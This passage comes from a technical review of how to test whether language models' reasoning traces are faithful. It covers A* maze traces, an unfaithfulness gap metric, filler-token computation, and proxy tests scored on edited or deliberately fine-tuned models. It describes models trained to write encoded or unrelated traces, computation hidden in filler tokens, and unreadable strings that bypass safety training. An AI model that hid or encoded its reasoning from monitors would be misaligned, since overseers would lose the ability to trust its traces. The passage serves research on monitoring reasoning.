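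A correct plan after an invalid trace shows that the model doesn't need a flawless run of A* to solve the maze, but the model may still have used the trace. For example, if a model adds the line "create 2 1 c2 c2" after closing (0, 1) in the small maze, the checker rejects the whole trace because (2, 1) isn't next to (0, 1). The other lines still contain the path, and the model could have taken its plan from them. The most common first error in the Searchformer-style model was a malformed line, which occurred in 31.1% of all responses, and the checker stops there without examining the rest of the trace.

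In 6.7% of the responses, the trace followed every rule of the search but the plan didn't match it. These made up about one in seven of the traces that followed the rules. Some of the mismatches may be copying errors, since a model can get a cell wrong when it reads a long path from its trace. Either way, a reader who relied on the trace would have expected a different plan.

### Traces swapped between mazes

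To test whether the content of the traces matters for accuracy, Stechly and colleagues shuffled them among the training problems. Each example kept its maze and correct plan, but the trace between them came from an A* search of another maze, with a different start and goal. The network learned to write a well-formed trace of an unrelated search and then solve the maze it was given. None of its traces was valid, yet it did better than the network trained on correct traces, slightly on Wilson mazes and by a wide margin on Drunkard's Walk mazes.

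Swapped traces also gave better results in the larger experiment, where the networks were trained on Searchformer-style mazes. The network trained on swapped traces solved 89.1% of new mazes of that kind, and the network trained on correct traces solved 56.2%. With different initial weights, the figures were 86.8% and 64.9%. With a different shuffle of the traces, the network trained on swapped traces solved 86.4%.

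Swapped traces also beat training on plans alone, by 51.6% to 35.1% on Wilson mazes. The content of an unrelated trace can't explain that gain. Stechly and colleagues speculate that intermediate tokens work as a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some text PA such that

P(the model solves T given T + PA) > P(the model solves T given T)

and nothing requires PA to make sense to a person. Known ways of bypassing a model's safety training give this some support, because some of them work by adding strings that people can't interpret.

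The error counts suggest that swapped traces may have done better than correct ones simply because they are easier to write. In the Searchformer-style experiment, the first error was a malformed line in 31.1% of responses from the network trained on correct traces, compared with 4.5% for the network trained on swapped traces. A network that imitates A* correctly has to keep track of the given maze for thousands of tokens, and it may fail before it reaches a usable plan. A network that writes about an arbitrary maze doesn't have this problem. Correct traces could therefore lower accuracy even if their content is useful.

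The swapped-trace network must get its plan from the maze description, because the trace did not help predict the plan during training. It is a rare example of a model whose traces are unfaithful almost by construction. Its success proves that a network of this design can solve many mazes without a relevant trace, but it does not prove that the separate network trained on correct traces does so.

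A valid trace therefore does not show that the network used it to find the path. A network trained on correct traces could write a perfect A* log and then either read the path from the log or find it from the maze description, as the swapped-trace network does. The checker would accept the trace in both cases because it examines only the text. To distinguish the two, an experimenter could replace the network's log at test time with a valid log for a different maze and see which maze the plan fits. Swapping traces in the training data does not answer this question because it produces a new network instead of testing the original one.

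### The unfaithfulness gap

The maze results describe networks after training. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, followed the relation between trace and answer while training was still going on. Their generator invents facts about 1,000 entities and builds four kinds of question from them:

- Comparison: which of several entities has the highest or lowest value of an attribute?
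- Sorting: what is their order by that attribute?
- Intersection: which entity meets all of several conditions?
- Composition: where does a chain of relations lead, for instance from a person to an employer, to its headquarters, to a country?

For a question about who is tallest, the trace lists the heights before the answer. If Alice is 65 inches tall, Bob 72 and Chloe 68, the correct output is "65, 72, 68, Bob". A 12-layer transformer is trained on individual facts about every entity, but on multi-step questions about only 90% of them. The test questions use the other 10%, so the network has to apply the procedure to entities that did not appear in any multi-step training question.

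Writing the steps helped on three of the four tasks. When sorting three entities, the network that wrote the steps answered 92% of the test questions correctly, compared with 18% for a network trained to answer directly. On two-step composition, their accuracies were 100% and 0%. Both networks failed at intersection.

Pengmei and colleagues define the unfaithfulness gap as

gap = final-answer accuracy − full-sequence accuracy

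where full-sequence accuracy requires both the trace and the answer to be correct. When the answer is a single entity, the gap equals the share of all questions that the network answers correctly after a wrong trace. Wang and colleagues' inconsistency ratios are based on the same cases.

In comparison and sorting, the gap between answer accuracy and full-sequence accuracy starts near zero because the network gets almost nothing right. It widens as answer accuracy rises first, then closes late in training as the two converge. With more entities per question, the gap peaks higher and closes later. Pengmei and colleagues interpret the gap as a shortcut, in which the network finds answers before it follows the procedure, and they recommend longer training to make the trace and answer consistent.

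Other explanations fit the same curves. A network that has learned to name one of the three people in the question, but has learned nothing about their heights, will be right a third of the time. Nearly all of those correct answers will follow a wrong trace, so guessing alone produces a gap of about 33 percentage points. The gap also includes trace errors that don't change the answer. If the network writes 65, 71, 68 and answers Bob, the trace is wrong, but the correct answer still follows from it. Longer lists give more opportunities for such errors, which could explain part of the higher peak.

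For sorting, the scoring adds to the gap. The answer gets partial credit for each entity in the right place, but the full sequence gets credit only if everything in it is right. If a network writes a perfect trace and then swaps two of the three names in the answer, it scores one third on the answer and zero on the full sequence. The larger gap that Pengmei and colleagues report for sorting may therefore be partly due to the scoring rule.

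A small gap doesn't prove faithfulness either. In one version of the intersection task with two conditions, the network listed the right candidates for each condition on every test question, but named the right entity only 1% of the time. The gap can't exceed answer accuracy, so it was at most one percentage point.

The gap therefore measures whether correct traces and correct answers occur together, and a closing gap doesn't show that the network has started to use the trace. Pengmei and colleagues also intervened on internal activations to find which ones the answer depended on. They found a clear chain of dependence in trained networks that wrote their steps when the task was composition, but not when it was comparison or sorting, even though the gap had closed in both of those tasks.

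Their advice to train for longer conflicts less than it appears to with the arithmetic experiments, where longer training on noisy steps made networks rely on the step less. The traces in this study contained no noise, and a network that writes correct steps but ignores them would have a gap of zero.

### The case against treating traces as reasoning

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop describing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking. They base this broad conclusion on this kind of evidence, much of it from their own group at Arizona State University, which also produced *Beyond Semantics*. Models learn from human writing, so it's unsurprising that their traces contain phrases such as "wait a minute" and "aha", which don't show that anything like a human realisation took place. Few people check long natural-language traces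 for validity. Where a program can check them, as with A*, models have given correct answers after invalid traces and performed well after training on irrelevant ones.

Kambhampati and colleagues also reject trace length as a measure of effort. The network trained on Wilson mazes solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls between start and goal. A* needs very little search on such a grid, but the network often wrote until it ran out of space. In an experiment, people who couldn't verify the answers themselves were more willing to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they were shown the trace or a summary. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that trust should come from checking the solution, for example with an external program.

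They claim only that a trace need not have an interpretable meaning and that users can't rely on it having one. They suggest that when a trace does make sense, this may be a "fortuitous coincidence" of similar text in the training data.

The practical warning is well supported, since a readable trace is poor evidence that the answer is correct. Their argument about causes is weaker. They write that no theory connects the meaning of the tokens to the solution, except that tokens change the probabilities of what comes next. But any written step that affects the answer has to work this way, including the steps a stepwise network follows in the arithmetic task. An experiment can test whether a token's effect corresponds to its meaning.

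The most serious objection is that pretrained language models may use traces differently from these models. A network trained from scratch on A* logs has encountered "create" and "close" only as symbols in those logs, and if the logs are irrelevant to the plans, training gives it no incentive to use them. Pretraining exposes a language model to a vast amount of text in which later sentences depend on earlier ones, so the model may have learned to use what it writes. Pengmei and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments don't show how large-scale pretraining affects reasoning traces.

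Stechly and colleagues offer some evidence on this point in the later version of their paper. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* log written as English sentences about adding and closing nodes. The table gives the share of correct plans.

| Test mazes | Plans only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
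| Kruskal | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first search | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Searchformer | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

They say these preliminary results suggest their findings can extend to pretrained models, because training with swapped traces greatly improved on the original model, which solved 1.3% of the Wilson mazes. But training on plans alone did as well or better on four of the five test sets, so the swapped traces contributed little or nothing. Training with correct traces beat training with swapped ones on all five, by 22.7 percentage points on depth-first mazes. On the three kinds of maze without loops, every correct plan also had a valid trace. This is nearly the reverse of the result for networks trained from scratch, and it favours the objection.

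This result is inconclusive because the sentences follow a fixed template, so the model was still imitating a format and not reasoning in its own words. Stechly and colleagues also note that its earlier training may have included maze problems. Kambhampati and colleagues cite their group's work on question answering, where pretrained models fine-tuned on incorrect traces did better than models fine-tuned on correct ones.

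They also argue that interpretable traces may become rarer as developers train models by reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. The maze experiments support this in part, since the effect of such training depended on the traces a network had already learned from. Stechly and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned from a mixture of correct and swapped traces, and tested them on Wilson mazes. When three quarters of the original traces had been swapped, plan accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%, while the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell from 30.3% to 13.2%. When only a quarter had been swapped, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 82.5% and the share with a valid trace rose from 84.9% to 91.9%.

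## What each proxy test would report on a reasoner whose method is known

We can check a proxy test by assuming a method of reasoning and working out what score the test would give it. The three ideal reasoners from the arithmetic task are simple enough for this. Each writes the same chain, 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, but only the stepwise reasoner is faithful, so a good test would pass it and fail the other two.

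Reading ordinary chains, however many, can't distinguish the three reasoners. In a correct chain the step determines the answer, so H(A | C) = 0, and the question adds no further information about the answer, so I(P; A | C) = 0. All three reasoners therefore have perfect sufficiency and completeness, and differ only in necessity, the third property that Jia and colleagues require.

The table shows how often each reasoner would pass each test, calculated from the definitions rather than measured in experiments. Wang and colleagues ran only an equivalent of mistake insertion on their networks. As in their experiments, the mistake replaces the 18 with a random number from 0 to 96, which will be 18 again one time in 97.

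| Test | Outcome that counts as faithful | Stepwise | Skip-step | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake insertion | answer changes | 99% | 0% | 98% |
| Mistake insertion, stricter scoring | answer follows from the inserted step | 100% | 1% | 2% |
| Paraphrase test | answer stays the same | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Early answering | answer changes | undefined | 0% | undefined |
| Filler replacement | answer changes | undefined | 0% | undefined |

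### Mistake insertion

The stepwise reasoner changes its answer unless the random number is 18, so the probability of a change is 96/97. The skip-step reasoner never changes its answer. A single edit therefore has a diagnosticity of 0.995 for this pair, counting ties as half.

The mixed reasoner is much harder to detect. If the step becomes 50 − 19, it no longer agrees with the question, so the reasoner draws a random value, which is almost certainly not 96. The probability of a change is (96/97)², or about 98%, and the diagnosticity for stepwise against mixed reasoning is 0.505. More test questions would help in principle, but small imperfections in a real network would easily hide a difference of one percentage point.

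Recording which answer the reasoner gives solves this problem. After the edit to 50 − 19, only the stepwise reasoner reliably switches to 31, so scoring whether the answer follows from the inserted step raises diagnosticity to about 0.99 against both unfaithful reasoners. INR discards this information, but Wang and colleagues used it when they measured distances from each ideal reasoner.

Stricter scoring requires knowing which answer the inserted step implies and letting the model choose it. In the television example from Lanham and colleagues, the mistake implied 6%, which was not among the options. The model followed the mistake as closely as it could, but strict scoring would have failed it.

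A one-step chain also has no later steps in which the model could correct the mistake. In a longer trace, the model may correct the mistake in the remaining steps and reach its original answer. If it used the corrected trace to do so, the test would count the unchanged answer as unfaithful even though the answer depended on the trace.

In one respect, the noisy synthetic data makes this test fairer than it is elsewhere, because the network has already been trained on mistakes of the same form as the inserted ones. With ε₂ = 0.1, about one training line in ten has a random number in the step. A network trained only on clean chains has never been given a step that conflicts with its question, so if its answer fits neither the question nor the step, the cause could be a learned comparison of the two expressions or just confusion.

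### Mistakes that do not change the answer

Mistake insertion can also fail a perfectly stepwise reasoner, as in the shortcut experiment, where the written step is d × c modulo 38. If a random number d′ replaces d, the correct answer to the step stays the same whenever (d − d′) × c is a multiple of 38. Out of 38 possible replacements, this is true of gcd(c, 38), the greatest common divisor of c and 38, so

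P(a stepwise reasoner keeps its answer) = gcd(c, 38) / 38

with gcd(0, 38) equal to 38. The next table, again a calculation, shows how often each ideal reasoner would keep its answer.

| Multiplier c | Stepwise | Mixed | Skip-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 8% | 100% |
| 19 | 50% | 51% | 100% |
| Average of these three | 52% | 53% | 100% |
| Average of all 38 multipliers | 8% | 10% | 100% |

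The experimenter can avoid failing a stepwise reasoner in this way by discarding edits that lead back to the original answer. That works for c = 2 and c = 19, because every remaining edit should change a stepwise reasoner's answer, but for c = 0 no edits remain.

Changing the multiplier in the step would, in theory, distinguish a stepwise reasoner from a skip-step reasoner. If 2 × 0 becomes 2 × 5, the stepwise reasoner answers 10 and the skip-step reasoner answers 0. But during training, the multiplier in the step is always copied from the question, so a trained network could be taking it from either place.

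Ordinary questions have the same problem when many different calculations lead to the same answer. If the question is whether the perimeter of the triangle exceeds 20 cm, a trace that gives the hypotenuse as 14 instead of 13 still supports "yes", so a model that relies entirely on the trace will keep its answer.

Cue verbalization has no meaningful counterpart in this task. The vocabulary consists of numbers, operators and arrows, so a network can't write that it answered 0 because the multiplier was 0. The multiplier appears in every step, so a judge would pass every trace if any mention counted, and none if the trace had to present the multiplier as a reason. These items also have no version without the cue, so the experimenter can't pick out the cases where the cue changed the answer.

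### Rewording the step

The arithmetic vocabulary has no synonyms, but different expressions can have the same value. For example, 18 − 19 and 19 − 20 both equal 96 modulo 97. If one replaces the other, the stepwise reasoner gets 96 from the new step, the skip-step reasoner still gets it from the question, and the mixed reasoner still gets matching values from the question and the step. All three pass, so the test's diagnosticity is 0.5.

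The skip-step reasoner passes because it ignores the whole step, including its wording, so a pass means little unless another test has shown that the network uses its trace.

A network that uses the step could still fail the paraphrase test. In training, the step always ends with the same operator and number as the question, so a network could take the 18 from the step and the "− 19" from the question without losing accuracy. If the step were paraphrased as 19 − 20, such a network would calculate 19 − 19 and answer 0 instead of −1. The test would count this as a sign of hidden information, but the error would come from reading "− 19" in the question instead of "− 20" in the step. Wang and colleagues changed only the first number of the step, so their results don't show whether their stepwise networks work this way.

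The expression 18 + 78 might be a better paraphrase, because it keeps the 18 and adding 78 is the same as subtracting 19 modulo 97. But it would still be unfamiliar after this question, because in training a question ending in "− 19" never precedes a step ending in "+ 78".

### Being able to do without the step

Early answering removes the step instead of altering it. The definitions of the stepwise and mixed reasoners don't cover this case, since they specify only what the reasoner does when there is a step. A skip-step reasoner presumably does as well without the step as with it, which is why its entry in the table is 0%.

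Two stepwise networks could get opposite results. Suppose one has also learned to compute 96 directly from 2 × 9 − 19, but does so only when no step is available. The other has never learned the two-operation calculation. Both answer from the step whenever there is one, so both satisfy the definition of stepwise reasoning. When the step is missing, the first network still answers 96 and counts as unfaithful, while the second changes its answer and counts as faithful. The test has measured whether each network can answer without the step, although both use the step when it is available.

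Within a single training run, a network also learns to work out the answer from the question before it stops responding to changes in the step. It must already be able to do this in the mixed phase, because it compares that answer with the step. Early answering would therefore probably indicate unfaithfulness at the start of the mixed phase, while mistake insertion would probably do so only at the end.

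Actually running the test on these networks would be difficult. Cutting the chain after the first arrow leaves

2 × 9 − 19 →

and in clean training data the next token is always the intermediate result. A well-trained network of any of the three kinds would therefore write 18. If the experimenter took that as its answer, it would differ from 96, and all three networks would count as faithful. The two numbers coincide only when the last number in the question is 0, which happens one time in 97. Adding a second arrow to signal that the answer should come next would create a sequence that never occurs in training. The experimenter could train the network on some chains without steps, but this would teach it the very ability that the test is supposed to detect.

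Language models are easier to test this way because they respond to instructions. Lanham and colleagues shorten the trace and then ask for the single most likely answer. This combination is a more natural input than a chain with a missing step. The result still indicates what the model can do with less text.

Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning can be faithful even if it is post hoc, meaning that the model settled on its answer before writing the trace. For example, a network doing skip-step reasoning might calculate 18 internally, subtract 19 to get 96, and write "18 − 19" as an accurate account of what it did, without using the written version. Early answering and mistake insertion would both classify this trace as unfaithful, which is correct only if faithfulness requires the answer to depend on the written step, rather than just requiring an accurate description.

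### Filler tokens that help computation

Filler replacement is hard to apply to the arithmetic chains because their vocabulary has no meaningless tokens. Replacing a step with 0 − 0, for example, would only introduce another mistake. The test assumes that filler such as dots cannot serve the same function as a trace, and other synthetic tasks allow a closer look at that assumption.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on the 3SUM problem. The input is a list of items of a few digits each, and the network must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. For each pair of items, the worked trace gives either their sum or a third item that cancels it.

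None of these sums depends on another, so a transformer can compute them all at once. In the method Pfau and colleagues describe, each dot gives the network a place to add one pair in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. The network then checks all the dots for a match before it answers.

They trained a 4-layer network on 10 million examples, half with worked traces and half with dots. On lists of 12 items, it got every test answer right using dots. A network trained to answer immediately got 66%, which they describe as nearly random, even though it made 25 passes through its training data instead of 5. The second task was to decode disguised digits and count the pairs that cancel. The best accuracies over five runs were 95.1% with worked traces, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

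Pfau and colleagues tested whether the network used the dots to compute its answer by freezing most of a trained network and retraining its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% at about 60% of the original number. On an easier version of the task that a network could solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for 100% accuracy.

The 3SUM networks also got every answer right with worked traces. Replacing those traces with filler would leave the answers unchanged, so the test would classify the traces as unfaithful. Yet a network could read the written sums when they are present and compute its own when it gets dots. Pfau and colleagues did not alter the written sums, so their experiments don't show whether the networks used them. As with early answering, the result shows that the network can reach its answer without the content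 of the trace.

Their networks learned to use dots only under favourable conditions. When trained on dots alone, with lists of 14 items, they reached about 71%, no better than immediate answering. They also failed in eight of nine runs when the worked traces were serial, with later steps depending on the results of earlier ones. In theory, too, the benefit of dots should be limited, because they let a transformer do more calculations side by side but don't add layers for calculations that have to happen in order. Filler replacement is therefore more informative on long serial problems, such as the one where accuracy fell to chance when He and colleagues erased the running products.

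When Pfau and colleagues wrote, commercial language models got no benefit from dots. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, do benefit, without special training. On problems that require working out one variable from another through a series of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2's from 18.4% to 36.4%. But Qwen 3 480B gained only slightly on a task about letters in words and not at all on addition.

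When DeepSeek V3 had to recall a fact and add a number to it, dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler, but accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower with scrambled numbers or letters. None of these fillers is relevant to the question, so if the answer changes when filler replaces the trace, the change may reflect how disruptive the filler is as well as the loss of the trace.

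Brauer and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity on the equation problems with no filler, with 25 dots and with written reasoning. They converted the internal state at each position into the tokens it most strongly predicted. With dots, the intermediate values appeared in much the same order through the layers as with no filler, but were spread over the dot positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Transplanting the internal states at the dots from one problem into another changed the answer in 34.7% of cases, so the model was using what it had computed there.

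This weakens the case for filler replacement as a test of whether a model uses its trace. If the model works differently with dots than with a written trace, getting the same answer in both conditions doesn't show how it used the trace. If filler improves the model's answers, however, that does show the model can perform useful computation that a reader of the text cannot see.

### Tests on models trained to reason unfaithfully

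Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, come closest to running several proxy tests on language models of known method. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to produce three kinds of unfaithful trace:

- For *post-hoc reasoning*, the prompt gives the correct answer and the model writes the original trace anyway.
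- For *encoded reasoning*, the model writes its trace in a fixed code that replaces numbers and key words with other words.
- For *internalised reasoning*, the model writes a trace for an unrelated problem and then answers the question it was given.

The experiment used three kinds of puzzle: making a string of 0s and 1s alternate in as few swaps as possible, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected group of 1s in a grid. These were chosen because another model, Qwen3-4B, solved at most 18% without a reasoning trace and at least 92.5% with one. A normally trained model should therefore need its trace.

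Their tests compare the probability of the original answer before and after a change to the trace. Necessity removes the trace, paraphrasability rewords it, and substantivity replaces it with a trace from another kind of puzzle. If p₀ is the original probability and p₁ is the probability after the change, the necessity score is

Nec = (log p₀ − log p₁) / −(log p₀ + log p₁)

The substantivity score has the same form. The paraphrasability score reverses the sign, so that a drop in probability gives a negative number. Liu and colleagues expected these results:

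| Training | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traces | positive | about 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalised | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
| Post-hoc | about 0 | unpredictable | unpredictable |

Each test detected the kind of unfaithfulness it was meant for, as measured by how far scores moved from the original model's. The signal for encoded reasoning was strongest early in training and tended to fade later, notably on the grid puzzle. Some of the other scores didn't match expectations. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer training might help in one case, and that part of the deviation may arise because encoded and internalised models are hard to keep accurate.

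This is useful evidence that different tests respond to different failures, but the training recipes make some of the results almost inevitable. When the researchers remove the post-hoc model's trace, the prompt still contains the correct answer, so the model can copy it. This proves the model can answer without the trace. When the trace is present, the model could be taking the answer from either the prompt or the trace, and Liu and colleagues did not insert a mistake into the trace to find out which.

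A similar problem affects substantivity. The internalised model was trained on irrelevant traces, but the other models were not, and at test time they also receive an instruction that was absent from their fine-tuning. The difference in scores may partly reflect these differences in training. A model that had lost the ability to solve the puzzles and was guessing would also show little change when one irrelevant trace replaced another, so the loss of accuracy is hard to rule out as an explanation.

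Because the necessity score compares logarithms, a small drop from near certainty can look like heavy reliance on the trace. If removing the trace lowers the probability of the answer from 90% to 10%, the score is 0.91. If removing it lowers the probability from 99% to 90%, the score is still 0.83, although the model remains confident without the trace.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for healthy reasoning and use the original model as a reference, assuming it had no serious problems. The paraphrase test's success on a model trained to write in code also does not establish that the test would find a code that emerged by itself.

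### Conditions for using each test

The triangle problem from the start shows what can go wrong in ordinary text. Suppose the trace gives the hypotenuse as 13, adds 5 + 12 + 13 and concludes that the perimeter is 30. Changing the first 13 to 16 may have no effect, because the sum still contains the correct value. Even if both values change, many models will have learned in training that 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a right triangle. A model could rely on its trace for unfamiliar triangles but use the side lengths it learned when the trace contradicts them.

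Random arithmetic largely avoids the problem of outside knowledge, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. Wang and colleagues drew 2,000,000 training chains from about 1.8 million possible questions, so about two thirds of the questions should have come up at least once. But a 3-layer network of that size is probably too small to memorise them.

| Test | Conditions for interpreting the result |
|---|---|
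| Mistake insertion | The mistake implies a different answer. The correct value isn't repeated elsewhere in the trace, and the model can't correct it from outside knowledge. Traces with mistakes are familiar inputs. |
| Early answering | The model can't calculate or recall the answer from the question alone. The removed steps aren't repeated in the part that remains. The model is used to answering after a partial trace. |
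| Filler replacement | The same conditions as for early answering apply. In addition, the filler neither supports hidden computation nor disrupts the model. |
| Paraphrase test | Another test has shown that the model uses the trace. The new wording keeps everything that later steps need and is a familiar kind of input. |
| Cue verbalization | The cue changes the answer, and no other route leads to the same change. The model can express the cue's influence in its trace. |

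Some researchers design tasks so that only one method leads to the answer. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) build tasks whose output reveals an intermediate computation that the model must have performed. They can then label a trace by whether it agrees with that computation.

In early answering, if a model can't solve a problem without its trace, removing the whole trace will change most of its correct answers, however the test is designed. If it can solve the problem without the trace, an unchanged answer doesn't show whether it used the trace when it had one. Mistake insertion can show this even when the model could answer from the question alone, provided that the question and the altered trace lead to different answers and the experimenter checks which one the model gives.

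## Tests scored on edited language models and on labelled traces

Liu and colleagues knew which faults they had trained into their models, but they had no model they knew to reason soundly. Zaman and Srivastava avoid needing one by comparing two edited copies of the same model, as in the Rihanna example. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity (presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025), provides two labelled explanations for every question, each faithful to only one of the copies.

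### Scoring a test on a pair of explanations

For the question about Rihanna, the experimenter prepares one explanation that she is a researcher and therefore not a singer, and another that replaces "researcher" with "lawyer". The researcher copy gets the question with each explanation, and a proxy test scores both. The test is right about this pair if the "researcher" explanation scores higher. For the lawyer copy, the correct order is reversed, so a test that always scores the same wording higher can't do well on both copies.

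Let F be the test's score, uᵢ the faithful explanation in pair i and vᵢ the unfaithful one. Diagnosticity over N pairs is then

D(F) = (1/N) Σ dᵢ

where dᵢ is 1 if F(uᵢ) > F(vᵢ), 0 if F(uᵢ) < F(vᵢ), and τ if the two scores are equal. The value of τ makes a large difference. A test that gives every explanation the same score gets 0.5 if ties count as half, but 0 if they count as failures.

The paper has two versions that treat ties differently. In the earlier one, some tests score exactly 0, which is possible only if ties earn nothing or the test gets every pair backwards. The revised scores fit half credit for each tie (τ = 1/2). One revised score on the 200-question multi-hop task is 0.682, which 136 wins and one tie would give after rounding. The nearest scores from whole numbers of wins would be 0.680 and 0.685. All the multi-hop scores in the earlier version correspond to whole numbers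 of wins.

### Tasks, models and edits

There are four tasks:

- *FactCheck* asks yes/no questions about single facts, such as whether the baseball player Satchel Paige plays baseball. Both copies contain a false fact, for instance that he plays hurling, and both should answer no.
- *Analogy* asks which country completes "Tokyo is to Japan like Yaoundé is to", with Cameroon and the Maldives as options. If Tokyo is the capital of Japan, the relation is that of a capital to its country. If an edit makes Osaka the capital, Tokyo is still a city in Japan, and the answer is still Cameroon.
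- *Object counting* asks, for example, how many of a dog, a saxophone and a horse are animals. The edits change which category an object belongs to but keep the total the same.
- *Multi-hop reasoning* uses questions that need several facts, such as whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. One set of facts gives Genghis Khan seven children and another gives him eleven. Both numbers exceed Caesar's three, so the answer is yes either way.

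Zaman and Srivastava edited two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B-it, in two ways. In-context editing puts the new facts in the prompt, with an instruction to use them, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. MEMIT changes the parameters that store a fact. The main results come from in-context editing, with explanations that the researchers prepared in advance and inserted where the model's own reasoning would go.

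They ran versions of four of the proxy tests on these explanations. Early answering kept only the first third of the explanation's characters. Filler replacement turned every character into three dots. For mistake insertion, a smaller model replaced one word with its opposite, and for the paraphrase test the same model reworded the explanation. The new facts stayed in the prompt in every test. Each test compared p, the probability of the model's top answer given the intact explanation, to p′, the probability of the same answer after the change.

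### Two versions with different rankings

The table shows the diagnosticity of each test in the earlier version. The first number in each cell is for Qwen and the second for Gemma.

| Test | FactCheck | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Filler replacement | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
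| Mistake insertion | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrase test | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

The earlier version calls the paraphrase test the most reliable. The test beat chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight combinations of task and model. Zaman and Srivastava also write that no metric exceeded 0.5 across all models and tasks. The paraphrase test did, though sometimes only narrowly, so they presumably mean that no metric exceeded 0.5 by a significant margin in every case. On the multi-hop task, no test was significantly better than chance.

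In the revised version, filler replacement ranks first, with scores from 0.561 to 0.893, and the paraphrase test ranks last among the tests that work on a reasoning trace. Scores for early answering and mistake insertion vary by task and model and are often near or below 0.5. The published abstract also ranks filler replacement best overall. The two versions would therefore lead readers to choose different tests.

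### How the scoring changes the ranking

The versions differ in how they turn p and p′ into a score:

| Test | Earlier score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering, filler replacement, mistake insertion | \|p − p′\| | p − p′ |
| Paraphrase test | 1 − \|p − p′\| | 1 − (p − p′) |

The earlier score measures only the size of a change in probability, while the revised score also includes its direction. Suppose the researcher copy gives "no" a probability of 0.95 after the "researcher" explanation and 0.60 after the "lawyer" explanation, which contradicts its prompt. With dots in place of either explanation, the probability is 0.90. The earlier score is 0.05 for the faithful explanation and 0.30 for the unfaithful one, so it wrongly ranks the unfaithful explanation higher. The revised scores are 0.05 and −0.30, which correctly rank the faithful explanation higher.

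In one of the paper's object-counting examples, the probability of the top answer rose from 0.85 with the explanation to 0.95 with dots. The earlier scoring would treat this rise as evidence that the explanation mattered to the answer, while the revised scoring treats it as evidence against that.

The new rule for ties also raises scores, but it can't explain all of the improvement. Gemma's diagnosticity for filler replacement on FactCheck was 0.280 when ties scored zero. Even if every other pair had been a tie, counting ties as half would have raised it only to 0.640, below the revised score of 0.893. By the same calculation, the rule can't fully explain Gemma's rise to 0.810 on analogy and 0.843 on object counting. If nothing else changed between the versions, the sign of the difference must explain much of the rise.

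The revised formula for the paraphrase test puts the faithful explanation at a disadvantage, because an answer that already has a probability of 0.95 has much less room to rise than one at 0.60. If rewording takes the faithful explanation from 0.95 to 0.93 and the unfaithful one from 0.60 to 0.70, the earlier formula gives scores of 0.98 and 0.90, in the correct order, while the revised formula gives 0.98 and 1.10, in the wrong order. The test is supposed to reward stability, but 1 − (p − p′) rewards a rise in probability. The test's fall from most reliable to last may therefore reflect the formula more than the test itself.

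The experiment also may not have used the formula as written. In a worked example about whether the novelist P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book was *The Hunger Games*, the probability falls from 0.59 to 0.36. The formula gives 0.77, but the paper prints −0.77, the result of (p − p′) − 1. If the experiment used that expression, it would have reversed the ranking of every pair, and a reported diagnosticity of 0.4 should be 0.6.

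The same example shows how a paraphrase can go wrong. The smaller model reworded the explanation and added a sentence giving the answer as "No". Until then, the original model had favoured "yes", against the evidence in its prompt. The change in its answer therefore hardly suggests that the original wording contained hidden information.

Taking the sign into account isn't always an improvement. Zhao, Sun and colleagues measure how much the final result depends on a single reasoning step. They use the size of the change without its sign because they want to know whether the model uses a step, whether or not the step helps. A misleading step can make an answer much less probable, and a signed score would rank that step below one with no effect. The signed score suits Causal Diagnosticity because its unfaithful explanations contradict the edited facts, so they tend to lower the probability of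 the answer.

### What the filler score measures

The revised version also varies the filler. Swapping the dots for stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks makes a moderate difference. For Qwen on the analogy task, diagnosticity ranges from 0.479 with dollar signs to 0.570 with dashes. What matters more is whether the filler repeats for every character, as the scores with dots show:

| Task | Qwen, repeating | Qwen, non-repeating | Gemma, repeating | Gemma, non-repeating |
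|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | 0.828 | 0.948 | 0.893 | 0.928 |
| Analogy | 0.561 | 0.786 | 0.810 | 0.962 |
| Object counting | 0.630 | 0.661 | 0.843 | 0.856 |
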